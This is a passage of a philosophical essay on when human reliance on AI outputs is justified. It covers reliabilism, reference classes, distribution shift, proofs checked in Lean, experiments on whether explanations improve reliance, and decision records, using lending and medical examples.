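Durán and Jongsma name the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin as an opponent who would exclude black-box algorithms from sensitive fields such as medicine. Rudin argues that people often don't have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. When the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, as in a loan application, a simple scorecard often predicts about as well as a complicated model. In such cases, the comparison with aspirin is much weaker, because few doctors would choose an unexplained drug over an equally effective one they understood.

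A readable model can also reveal mistakes that testing misses. In a study by Caruana and colleagues that Durán discusses, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. This was statistically accurate, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would only have confirmed its accuracy, but a doctor who could read the rule that asthma lowers the risk would have seen the problem immediately.

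A reliabilist can reply that the model reliably predicted deaths under normal care, and that the mistake was using it for a different task. This is correct, but somebody still has to notice that the tasks are different.

A user who can't see the grounds for an output may not notice when they don't fit an unusual case. Suppose a scorecard adds points for a recent change of address because people who move often are more likely to miss payments. One applicant moved because her building burned down. An officer with the scorecard can see that the usual reason for these points doesn't apply to her, while an officer with only an opaque score may know about the fire without knowing whether, or how much, the move affected the score.

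Smart and colleagues raise the same problem for prisoners whose risk scores affect their sentences, since nobody can present extenuating circumstances to the model. They accept that a model's reliability can justify believing its output. But they argue that decisions with serious consequences also need moral justification, which requires that the people affected can challenge the output and hold someone accountable. They want organisations to set up human procedures around such models so that people can do both.

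Durán and Jongsma agree that reliability is not enough to justify acting. In their example, an algorithm detects an increased risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some physicians would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because of the side effects. Both choices are compatible with the same reliable prediction. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, a commentary on their article, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of their arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

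Durán and Jongsma's reply to Rudin is less successful. They argue that a tool for explaining a black box is itself an algorithm, so people need a reason to trust the tool as well. This is a good objection to explanations added afterwards, but Rudin wants models that don't need such a tool. Durán and Jongsma also reply that insisting on interpretable models may defeat the purpose of using AI, which is a much stronger argument for X-rays or free text than for loan applications. If a lender can get the same accuracy from a scorecard, it has little reason to use anything else.

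Looking for the features a model uses can help even with images. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) discusses a model that seemed excellent at detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The positive and negative images came from different collections, and the model had partly learned to tell the collections apart, for example by the space above the patients' shoulders. Vandenburgh compares relying on such a model to reading the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. A belief formed this way may be true and even justified, but it is not knowledge. Vandenburgh thinks people should trust a model only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

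This standard seems too strict for action. Physicians often have to treat patients on the basis of a diagnosis that is only probable, and the threshold rule can justify this. But the example still matters in practice, because a model that depends on the space above the shoulders will probably do worse at a hospital that positions its patients differently, and this weakness does not show up in its test results.

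### Choosing the reference class

A lender might test an opaque model on 1,000 past borrowers and find that it correctly predicts whether they repaid in 95 per cent of cases. The model may still be right in only 60 per cent of cases like the current applicant's.

| Borrowers | Number | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit history in the country | 900 | 890 | 98.9% |
| Arrived in the country within the past two years | 100 | 60 | 60% |
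| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Ms D arrived last year. If the officer needs to be at least 80 per cent sure, the figure for all borrowers would justify relying on the prediction, but the figure for new arrivals would not. Both figures are correct, but the second is clearly more relevant to her.

But Ms D is also a nurse. Suppose 20 of the 100 new arrivals were nurses, and the model was right about 18 of them. That 90 per cent rate is above the officer's threshold again. With only 20 cases, however, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent. If the officer also considers that Ms D works part-time and has two children, there may be no similar borrowers left to count.

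This is the reference class problem. An individual belongs to many classes, and different classes give different probabilities. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Reichenbach's 1949 statement of the problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains why adding detail does not solve it. If we include everything we know about a person, too few examples remain for statistics, so we have to choose what to leave out.

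Valid medical risk models can disagree about the same patient for this reason. Stern (2010) argues in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* that a patient may not have a single true risk, so such disagreements may not be just statistical noise around a true figure.

The problem also affects the first premise of computational reliabilism, which refers to "a reliable process" without specifying which one. The prediction about Ms D came from the lender's model, but also from the lender's model applied to new arrivals, and from that model applied to nurses who are new arrivals. Philosophers call this the generality problem. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998), Conee and Feldman point out that beliefs based on sight are fairly reliable in general, but recognising a maple tree by the distinctive look of its leaves is much more reliable. A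 reliabilist has to say which process's reliability determines whether a belief is justified.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem. If probabilities are predictions made by models, two models can give Ms D different probabilities without contradicting each other. This may answer the philosophical question of which probability is true, but the officer still has to decide whether to rely on the prediction.

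Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. For Ms D, this is probably the class of new arrivals, with some allowance for the good results among nurses. If she differs from all the tested borrowers in a way that could well matter, the track record provides little evidence about her, however good it is overall.

An officer can follow this advice only if the lender or its supplier reports results for separate groups. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) warn in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that good overall performance can hide failures in subgroups, and they include results by subgroup among their indicators of reliability. They also say that reliability gives only defeasible reasons to accept an output, meaning that other information can overturn them.

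Durán also acknowledges that an algorithm may be reliable in one place but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. This disagreement is a good reason not to assume that an American track record applies elsewhere, though it does not prove that the system was wrong.

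Lenders have a further difficulty because they never find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Their records therefore contain little direct evidence about people the model rates as high-risk, such as Ms A.

### When the cases change

A track record can also go out of date, even if nobody changes the model. Suppose new arrivals increase from 10 to 30 per cent of the lender's applicants. If the model remains as accurate as before within each group, its overall accuracy falls from 95 to about 87 per cent. If a recession then reduces its accuracy for people with long credit histories to 80 per cent, overall accuracy falls to 74 per cent.

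The lender may not discover this for a year or more, because loans take time to go bad. Other systems get feedback sooner. Some fraud-detection software treated sudden purchases of garden equipment as suspicious, but such purchases stopped being a good sign of fraud when the Covid-19 pandemic changed what people bought. Smart and colleagues recommend regularly checking that a model still fits the population it is used on.

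A good record can mislead when it was earned under different conditions. The guidance software on the first Ariane 5 flight included parts that had worked on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 followed a different flight path, and its horizontal velocity was too large for the space the software had reserved for that number. The rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) responds to an objection by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argues that a single very serious error can be enough to stop regarding an algorithm as reliable, even if it hardly changes the error rate. For example, a face-recognition program that has always found the right suspect might then identify an innocent person. Durán replies that such errors occur when an indicator of reliability is missing, incorrect or inadequate. In the case of Ariane 5, nobody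 had adequately checked whether the old software suited the new rocket.

The threshold rule helps separate two parts of Humphreys's objection. The harm done by an error affects how sure people need to be before they rely on an output. The error should also lower their estimate of the algorithm's reliability if it reveals a fault that could affect other cases. A serious error can be a reason to stop using an algorithm even if it is as accurate as everyone thought.

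### 83 per cent and one patient

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. In the study, the diagnostic system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36 per cent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

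Suppose a doctor consults the system about a real patient, Mr E, and it names a rare disease. The probability that he has it may not be 83 per cent, because he may not resemble the patients in the test. Medical journals tend to publish unusual cases, and a case can be used in the test only if someone eventually diagnosed it.

As in breast cancer screening, the chance that a positive result is correct depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a system diagnoses a disease in 90 per cent of the patients who have it and 10 per cent of those who don't. That diagnosis is correct 90 per cent of the time in a collection of published cases where half the patients have the disease, but only about 8 per cent of the time in a clinic where one in 100 does.

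Simulated cases also leave out some difficulties of real ones. Mr E may forget to mention a trip abroad, and real tests can be painful, slow or impossible. The physicians in the study were generalists, so the comparison does not show whether Mr E would do better with a specialist.

The figures also don't show how well a doctor would do with the system's help. Ferrario and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies, which found that people with AI support often did better than people alone, but on average no better than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A doctor might reject some of the system's correct diagnoses and accept some of its mistakes.

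The result is still strong evidence that the system can help with hard cases. If Mr E's illness has puzzled a generalist and no specialist is available, ignoring the suggestion would be unreasonable. The study gives the doctor a good reason to test for the disease, but a much weaker reason to start a dangerous treatment without a test.

A good test makes the choice of reference class less important. Suppose a test confirms 95 per cent of correct diagnoses and 5 per cent of incorrect ones. A positive result would raise the probability that the diagnosis is right from 83 per cent to 99 per cent, or from 50 per cent to 95 per cent. But if the probability started at 8 per cent, as in the clinic, it would rise only to about 63 per cent, so the doctor would still need to know roughly which class Mr E belonged to.

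### Checking the output itself

Some outputs can be checked so well that the system's track record hardly matters. If a system gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying them. Finding the factors is harder than checking them, but the check is equally good whether they came from a mathematician, a computer or a lucky guess.

Machine-checked proofs work in a similar way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. This problem in theoretical computer science had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant grows no faster than a fixed power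 of the table's size. The proofs establish that, over ordinary numbers, no method of calculating the permanent stays within any such limit.

Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean's small core program checks that every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails. People can therefore rely on the theorem without knowing how the models found the proof, since that is a matter of discovery rather than justification.

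Suppose an AI system produces a million proofs, of which 10 per cent are correct, and a checker accepts all the correct ones and one in a million of the faulty ones. It would accept 100,000 correct proofs and, on average, about one faulty proof. People can therefore get highly reliable results from a system that is usually wrong, provided they use only the proofs that pass. The accepted proofs are almost as reliable in classes where the system does unusually badly.

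This approach still depends on reliabilism, because people have to trust the checker. But verifying that a small program applies fixed rules correctly is far easier than predicting how a large model will behave on an unfamiliar problem. Specialists can read the core program and write a second checker to compare with the first.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. For example, in Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, which cannot be negative, so a theorem that uses subtraction could mean something different from the ordinary version. For VP ≠ VNP, a reader needs to compare the formal definitions of the permanent and of the permitted calculations with the usual ones. This is much less work than checking the whole proof, but it requires someone who understands the problem.

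Readers also need to know which assumptions a proof uses. Lean lets users add their own axioms, and a proof that relies on a false axiom does not establish that the theorem is true. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, but a person has to decide whether they are acceptable. A successful check also does not show whether a theorem is important or give anyone an intuitive understanding of why it is true.

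Most outputs have no such checker. A formal proof contains everything needed to check it, but Ms A's score is a prediction about events that have not happened yet. Even if she repaid a loan, that would not settle whether the score was right.

Checks on other kinds of output usually cover only some of the ways the output can be wrong. Software tests can reveal faults only in the situations they cover, and looking up the citations in a legal draft cannot reveal a relevant case that the draft omits. The lender can confirm that a credit file belongs to the applicant, which would have prevented Ms A's refusal. It would still need evidence from similar borrowers to know whether the model's prediction from the correct file was any good.

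## Whether an explanation can establish that reliance was appropriate

Few outputs come with a proof that a small program can check, but many come with an explanation. Suppose Ms A complains, and the officer who refused her points to a line on the screen: "Two recent defaults raised the score from 0.4 to 0.8." The officer's defence rests on an argument like this:

1. The explanation is faithful.
2. It names the factors that produced the output.
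3. Those factors are good grounds for the output.
4. Relying on the output was therefore appropriate.

Much of the demand for explainable AI depends on the idea that explanations help people rely on AI appropriately. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that people often promote explanations for this purpose, because an explanation could in principle give clues about whether an output is reliable.

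Ms A's case is a counterexample. The explanation is faithful and names her recent defaults, which are among the best reasons a lender can have to expect trouble. But the officer should have phoned her if the screen also showed the wrong date of birth, and could reasonably rely on the score if it showed only a name. As in Zhao's argument about logs, the explanation is the same in both situations, so it can't establish which one the officer was in.

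### Faithful, but to what?

The officer usually has to trust that an explanation is faithful. The available tests catch different failures, and someone with forty files to clear in a day can't run any of them. The lender could solve this for a simple scoring model by having its software rerun every application without the factor the explanation names. Nobody has an equally easy check for a language model that writes its own reasons.

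Faithfulness may also matter less for a single decision than it seems to. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a decision-maker by letting them check the answer, and that an unfaithful explanation can be good enough for this. Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 misdescribes what happens inside the model, but anyone who follows it can confirm that the total is 95. The weights of a large linear model are a perfectly faithful explanation, but there are far too many of them for a person to use. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system is good at.

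An explanation can also name real causes but omit what the reader most needs. In an example from Fok and Weld, a system labels a film review as positive and highlights the sentences that praise the special effects and the theme. Those sentences may well have produced the label, and someone who reads only the highlights will find them convincing. But the reviewer then complains about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible.

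The problem is worse when the missing fact was never in the input. If Mr B lost his job last week and the application form has no question about this, even a complete explanation of his score of 0.1 will not include it. An explanation lists what affected the output, but sometimes the best reason to doubt an output is a fact that should have affected it and didn't.

### Good grounds and right answers

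Ms A's defaults show that good factors can lead to a wrong answer when the input is false. They can also lead to one when the input is true, because about one in ten applicants like Mr B will default no matter how sound the reasons for lending to them are.

A system can also reach a right answer from bad factors. Fok and Weld imagine a system that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. This should worry a doctor, but the patient may still have cancer. They warn that people may reject a correct answer because its explanation is wrong. A doctor who avoids that mistake still has to make the diagnosis from scratch, so the system has saved no time.

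Relying on such a shortcut can sometimes be appropriate. Suppose a hospital's doctors send the patients they most suspect of having cancer to one scanner, which leaves a small mark on every image. If 90 per cent of those patients have cancer, a model that has learned to detect the mark will be right nine times in ten when it reports cancer in that group. The mark is medically irrelevant, but the output is statistically reliable, at least until the hospital replaces the scanner. However, the doctor who chose the scanner already suspected cancer, and the output only reflects that suspicion. Treating it as a second opinion would count the same opinion twice. Whether the shortcut makes reliance inappropriate therefore depends on what the doctor already knows, which the explanation does not include.

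The explanation doesn't contain a standard for "good grounds" either. "Two recent defaults raised the score" describes the model. To decide whether defaults are good grounds for a refusal, the officer needs to know how often people with recent defaults fail to repay, what each kind of mistake costs, and which facts the law allows lenders to use.

Readers who lack such a standard tend to use their own expectations. Martens and colleagues describe a doctor who follows flawed advice because the explanation doesn't conflict with the doctor's view of the case, even though the model itself conflicts with it. Fok and Weld say that when the factors in an explanation do look odd, people often find it easier to explain away the mismatch with their expectations. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites research showing that people may scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion,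 and applies this finding to advice on personal and moral questions. An explanation that sounds familiar can pass these informal tests without being any more likely to accompany a right answer.

If the lender calculates the contributions only after Ms A complains, they may be useful to her, but they cannot have been among the officer's reasons.

The conclusion follows if we add the premises that the inputs are true, that the factors predict repayment well enough to meet the threshold for acting, and that the officer had no other reason for doubt. But it then depends mostly on those premises, which need support from somewhere other than the explanation.

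### Treating the explanation as evidence

A more modest claim is that an explanation changes how likely the output is to be right. By Bayes' rule, the probability after seeing some sign e is

P(right | e) = P(e | right) × P(right) / [P(e | right) × P(right) + P(e | wrong) × P(wrong)]

Suppose a system gives 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are right. A sensible-looking explanation accompanies 95 per cent of the right outputs and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, which is 855 right outputs and 80 wrong ones. The probability that an output with such an explanation is right is therefore 855 out of 935, or 0.914, barely higher than the 0.9 for all outputs.

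Now suppose the explanation sometimes contains a sign of a shortcut, such as a highlighted mark outside the lung, and that this sign appears with 2 per cent of right outputs and 40 per cent of wrong ones. The sign then appears with 18 right outputs and 40 wrong ones, so the probability that an output with the sign is right drops to 18 out of 58, or 0.31.

| What the reader sees | Right outputs that have it | Wrong outputs that have it | Probability that the output is right |
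|---|---|---|---|
| A sensible-looking explanation | 855 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 0.914 |
| An explanation that does not look sensible | 45 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 0.69 |
| A sign of a shortcut | 18 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 0.31 |
| No sign of a shortcut | 882 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 0.936 |

How sensible an explanation looks matters only to the extent that it differs between right and wrong outputs. If wrong outputs nearly always come with sensible explanations, a sensible explanation gives almost no support for relying on an output. Looking for a shortcut and finding none gives better support (0.936) than reading a sensible explanation.

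These numbers are invented to illustrate how explanations could work better as defeaters than as support, so they aren't evidence that real explanations do. If only 5 per cent of wrong outputs had sensible explanations, seeing one would raise the probability that the output is correct to 0.994. The starting point also matters, because a probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 0.1 but fall by as much as 0.9.

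Suppose relying on a right output gains one point and relying on a wrong one loses four, so that relying is worthwhile only if the output has more than a 0.8 probability of being right. An officer who relies on all 1,000 outputs gets 900 − 400 = 500 points. Relying only on those with sensible explanations gives 855 − 320 = 535, and relying on all except those with a sign of a shortcut gives 882 − 240 = 642. A sensible explanation never changes what this officer does, since the probability was already 0.9. The extra 35 points come entirely from not relying on the 65 outputs whose explanations did not look sensible. But a sensible explanation could change the decision of someone just below the threshold, since it would raise a probability of 0.78 to about 0.81.

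### What people do with explanations

An officer can use an explanation this way only by noticing the right signs and giving them roughly the right weight. Experiments suggest that people often fail to do this.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The participants saw photographs, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1, which was right about 75 per cent of the cars. Three independent car experts had determined the correct answers. Some participants also saw the model's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the technical details alone. Two of the four groups received written explanations.

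| What the group saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Overall advice and the separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice with an explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| All three verdicts, each with an explanation | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

The last column shows what the study calls "appropriate reliance". It rose from group to group because people followed the advice more often, and most of the advice was right. They did not get noticeably better at telling right advice from wrong. They followed right advice about 12 percentage points more often than wrong advice when they saw only the overall advice, and about 13 points more often when everything was on the screen.

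Someone who always followed the advice would have scored 75 per cent, more than any group did. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5 per cent of their decisions, and the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those cases. An override could still have been reasonable, because participants got no feedback after each car on whether they had been right and so had little chance to learn how good the advice was.

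Across the two pairs of groups, explanations led people to follow correct advice more often, in 74.6 per cent of cases rather than 69.9. People overrode wrong advice in 37.7 per cent of cases with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The explanations therefore improved decisions in this experiment. But if the model had been less accurate than the participants, following it more often would probably have made their decisions worse.

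The separate verdicts show most clearly how people can mistake uninformative agreement for support. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. Yet when the verdicts agreed, seeing them made people follow right advice more often (80.0 per cent of the time, up from 70.8) and catch fewer errors (25.0 per cent, down from 37.5). Seeing them disagree had no effect on either rate. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so even in ordinary use they could share its mistakes.

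Earlier studies also found this pattern. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. The AI's help improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reported that people could to some extent tell when an AI was wrong, and that explanations did not significantly affect this ability.

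Later reviews mostly agree. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. In a comparison covering 7,706 participants, people performed only slightly better with AI advice and explanations than with AI advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. The type of explanation (attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant difference.

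### More favourable results

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is more encouraging. It used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone, and the gain was larger in studies where the AI gave explanations.

This doesn't show that the explanations helped people catch errors. People would also do better than they do alone if explanations simply persuaded them to follow an AI that was better than they were. In the studies that tested the AI by itself, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also describe the comparison as exploratory, since the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways.

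The best evidence that people can learn to use explanations well comes from Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reanalysed 74 earlier studies, separating those in which participants were told the correct answer after each case from those in which they were not. When people had explanations but no feedback, person and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better.

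The result makes sense under Bayes' rule, because someone who learns how each case turned out can discover which kinds of explanation tend to accompany errors, while someone without feedback has to guess. But the evidence is thin. The positive figure comes from 24 results, its margin of error includes zero, and none of the 74 studies compared people with and without feedback in the same experiment. Lenders would also struggle to meet this condition, because their feedback is slow and incomplete.

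Raees and Papangelis found similarly mixed results for measures meant to improve reliance, which include explanations. Seven of the studies they reviewed reported a positive effect, five a negative one, and six no explicit effect. The same kind of explanation can have both good and bad effects. *Show me the evidence* (2026), on fact-checking with AI, cites research as finding both that written explanations helped people spot untrustworthy news articles as accurately as professional journalists and that such explanations can lead to over-reliance.

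### Contradictions and sources

Kim and colleagues gave 308 people hard factual questions, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta, whose responses they had prepared with existing chatbots. When the answers came without sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2 to 78.2 per cent and with wrong answers from 78.2 to 82.8 per cent. Agreement with wrong answers was high even without an explanation because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

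Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of them there. None of the 12 explanations for right answers contained a contradiction. If those rates held generally, a user who initially gave an answer a 0.9 probability of being right and found no contradiction could raise that probability only to 0.923, while a contradiction would almost certainly mean the answer was wrong. Twenty-four explanations are far too few to establish such rates, but we would expect this pattern if explanations are better for exposing errors than for ruling them out.

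The contradictions made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but people still accepted most of them. They agreed with 83.3 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7 per cent when it contradicted the answer. The responses were short and required no special knowledge, so a contradiction in a long medical or legal text would probably be much easier to miss.

Links to sources worked better than explanations. When Theta gave sources and no explanation, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones: agreement with right answers rose from 67.2 to 73.4 per cent, and agreement with wrong answers fell from 78.2 to 68.2 per cent. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source reached the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had sources but did not open them. Some of this difference may be due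 to the kind of person who opens sources. Most participants (189 of the 308) never opened one.

A survey in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a similar pattern. People who said they relied more on an AI when judging claims also used its explanations somewhat more, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less. The correlations were small, and they can't show whether looking at evidence makes people more cautious or cautious people are more likely to look at evidence.

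### Explanations that let people check the answer

The strongest defence of explanations is that most experiments have tested the wrong kind. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that descriptions of how a model weighed its inputs rarely make this possible.

Their main example is a maze. An AI reports that there is a way through and draws the path. Finding a path may take a long time, but anyone can follow the drawn line and see whether it crosses a wall. A person shown the path can accept the AI's answer if the path works and search for themselves only if it doesn't, whereas a person given only the answer would have to trust the AI or solve the maze.

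A wrong answer of "yes" never comes with a valid path, so by Bayes' rule, seeing a valid path raises the probability that the answer is right almost to certainty, whatever it was before. The only remaining doubt is whether the person followed the path correctly. In this situation, an explanation can support an answer as strongly as a defeater can count against one.

Fok and Weld classified 29 earlier tests of AI explanations by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether the person and AI together did better than either alone.

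| Could people verify the answer from the explanation? | Tests | Did person and AI together beat both alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | In all 5 |
| No | 24 | In 3, but people also managed it with the AI's answer and confidence and no explanation |

One of the 21 outright failures was a lending task in which people saw how much each fact about the borrower had contributed to the AI's output. The split in the table is very clean, but Fok and Weld proposed their theory to explain results that already existed. Those results would be stronger evidence for the theory if it had predicted them.

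Partial verification can help too. Fok and Weld expect that a line covering 90 per cent of the path would be useful, because it makes the rest easy to find. But a small change in the question can mean that a path no longer verifies the answer. If a maze has three exits and the AI claims that one is the nearest, a path to that exit proves only that it is reachable. To check the claim, the person would need the shortest path to each of the three. An explanation may also be able to confirm an answer but not refute it, since a path that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no solution.

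When people can check answers well, even a poor system is useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80 per cent of images correctly and has help from an AI that is right about only 10 per cent. If the AI's explanations always show which of its answers are right, this person accepts those and classifies the rest alone, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 per cent.

This kind of explanation can establish that reliance was appropriate, provided the person carried out the check. Unlike in the officer's argument, the path doesn't have to be faithful to how the AI found its answer, and nobody has to judge whether the AI's factors were good grounds.

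Ms A's score has no equivalent of a path because, as Fok and Weld point out, the details of a case often don't determine what a person will do. An explanation that pointed to the two defaults could still have helped the officer, who could have checked them with a phone call.

### Measuring what an explanation is worth

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) offer a way to test such claims. They value an explanation by how much it improves decisions and estimate this in three stages.

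1. Before involving any people, define the possible facts, the available actions and the payoff for each combination. Then calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do knowing only the general rates, and how well with the details of each case. The difference is the most that any explanation could help such a decision-maker achieve.
2. Observe what people decide without the explanation, and calculate how much of that potential gain they have missed.
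3. Give the explanation to a random half of the participants and compare their average payoff with that of the others.

In symbols, the ideal decision-maker who has information V can expect a payoff of

R(V) = E[ max over a of E( u(a, s) | V ) ]

where s is the true state of affairs, a is the action and u is the payoff. The inner part picks the best action for each thing the decision-maker might see, and the outer part averages over all of them.

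In the example with 1,000 outputs, the ideal decision-maker would score 500 points knowing only the general rates. If the case details were enough to tell every right output from every wrong one, the score would be 900, so the details can add at most 400 points. The sensible-looking explanation by itself adds 35 of those points, and the sign of a shortcut adds 142.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed only from the input and the output has no value to an ideal decision-maker who already has the full input and the output, because it can't contain any information that they lack. Such explanations help real people only because real people miss things. The result does not apply to someone who hasn't seen the input. Ms A did not know what was in her file, so "two recent defaults" gave her new information. The result also does not apply to a source that a chatbot retrieves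 from elsewhere, since the source is not computed from the question and the answer alone.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations clearly helped in one of them. In that experiment, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, and everyone could see the AI's prediction. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting words at random raised it by 7, so people may have gained much of this improvement without learning anything true about the AI's reasons. In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the effects of explanations ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. The calculations had suggested that the effects would be small, because the explanations contained almost no useful information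 that people's own judgements didn't already reflect.

The method can also test explanations based on a model's internals. Guo and colleagues trained one model with toxic comments and another without, then asked a judge to tell which was which from the most important features active inside the model. Showing the judge one feature made no difference to its accuracy, while showing it five raised accuracy by 4 points. Three features held nearly all the useful information, so the judge failed to use much of what it had. The judge was a language model standing in for a person, so human auditors might do better or worse.

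Guo and colleagues think their approach refutes Fok and Weld, because an explanation can help without verifying anything. It might show people that a model is unreliable and so lead them to use their own knowledge. They are right about this, but Fok and Weld set a higher standard, that a person and an AI together should do better than either alone. The experiment with fake hotel reviews doesn't meet that standard. Its AI was much better than the participants, who could improve a great deal just by following it more.

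A lender could use the three stages to decide whether to show its officers explanations. It would need the outcomes of many past cases, and the result would be an average over all its officers and applicants. The lender would have to look at its records to find out whether the officer who refused Ms A had opened the explanation, or whether the same screen had shown the wrong date of birth.

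## Whether a record can establish that reliance was appropriate

Suppose the lender does look, and its record of the refusal is true and complete. The officer opened Ms A's file, read the score of 0.8, compared it with the cut-off of 0.45 and sent the refusal, exactly as the lender's manual requires. The lender might defend the officer like this:

1. The record shows that the officer followed the procedure.
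2. The procedure was adequate for this kind of case.
3. Relying on the score was therefore appropriate.

The log is good evidence that the officer followed the manual, but it doesn't show whether the manual was adequate. If the manual requires officers to accept any file that matches the applicant's name, the log will show them doing so every time. To judge whether a name match is good enough, somebody has to know how often it brings up the wrong person's file, how much harm a wrongful refusal does and what a phone call costs. Those figures come from other cases, or from a choice about whose losses to count.

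The phrase "this kind of case" also needs care. The list of steps is the same even when the screen shows the wrong date of birth for Ms A, so the officer could follow a reasonable manual exactly and still be wrong to rely on the score.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) similarly distinguishes compliance evidence, which shows that people followed a process, from governance evidence, which lets someone judge whether the process was adequate to the risks.

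Even a finding about the procedure can require more than a list of events. Suppose the manual says officers must be able to overrule the score. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, points out that a bare log can't establish whether a person was able to intervene, because it omits whether they had the authority and enough time. To support such a yes-or-no finding, a record has to classify events in the terms the law uses and preserve the relations between them. Janssen excludes evaluative questions such as fairness from this test, and whether a procedure was good enough is also an evaluative question.

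### A fraud score of 0.72

In an example from Solozobov, a model gives a payment a fraud score of 0.72. The system sends payments to a reviewer only if they score at least 0.75, so this one goes through, and it later proves fraudulent. Replaying the decision gives the same score and the same outcome. This confirms that the system applied its rule, but an investigator also needs to know whether 0.75 was the right threshold for this type of payment.

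Whether reliance was appropriate depends on facts outside the calculation. Assume for simplicity that the score is an accurate probability of fraud and that a reviewer always recognises fraud. A review is then worthwhile if the probability times the loss exceeds the cost of the review, so the right threshold is the cost divided by the loss. If a review costs 15 euros and the payment is 20 euros, the threshold should be 15/20, or 0.75. At a score of 0.72, the expected loss is 14.40 euros, which is less than the cost of a review, so letting the payment through was sensible. For a payment of 2,000 euros, the threshold should be 0.0075 and the expected loss at the same score is 1,440 euros, so the payment should have been reviewed.

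A record would be more useful here if it also gave the reasons for the threshold, including who set it, which payments it was meant for and what figures it was based on. Solozobov wants records to include this context as well as the score and the rule. The proposal is based on an analysis of system designs rather than a trial in a working organisation. An investigator could then examine the reasons for the threshold, but would still have to decide whether they were good.

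### Four properties of a decision record

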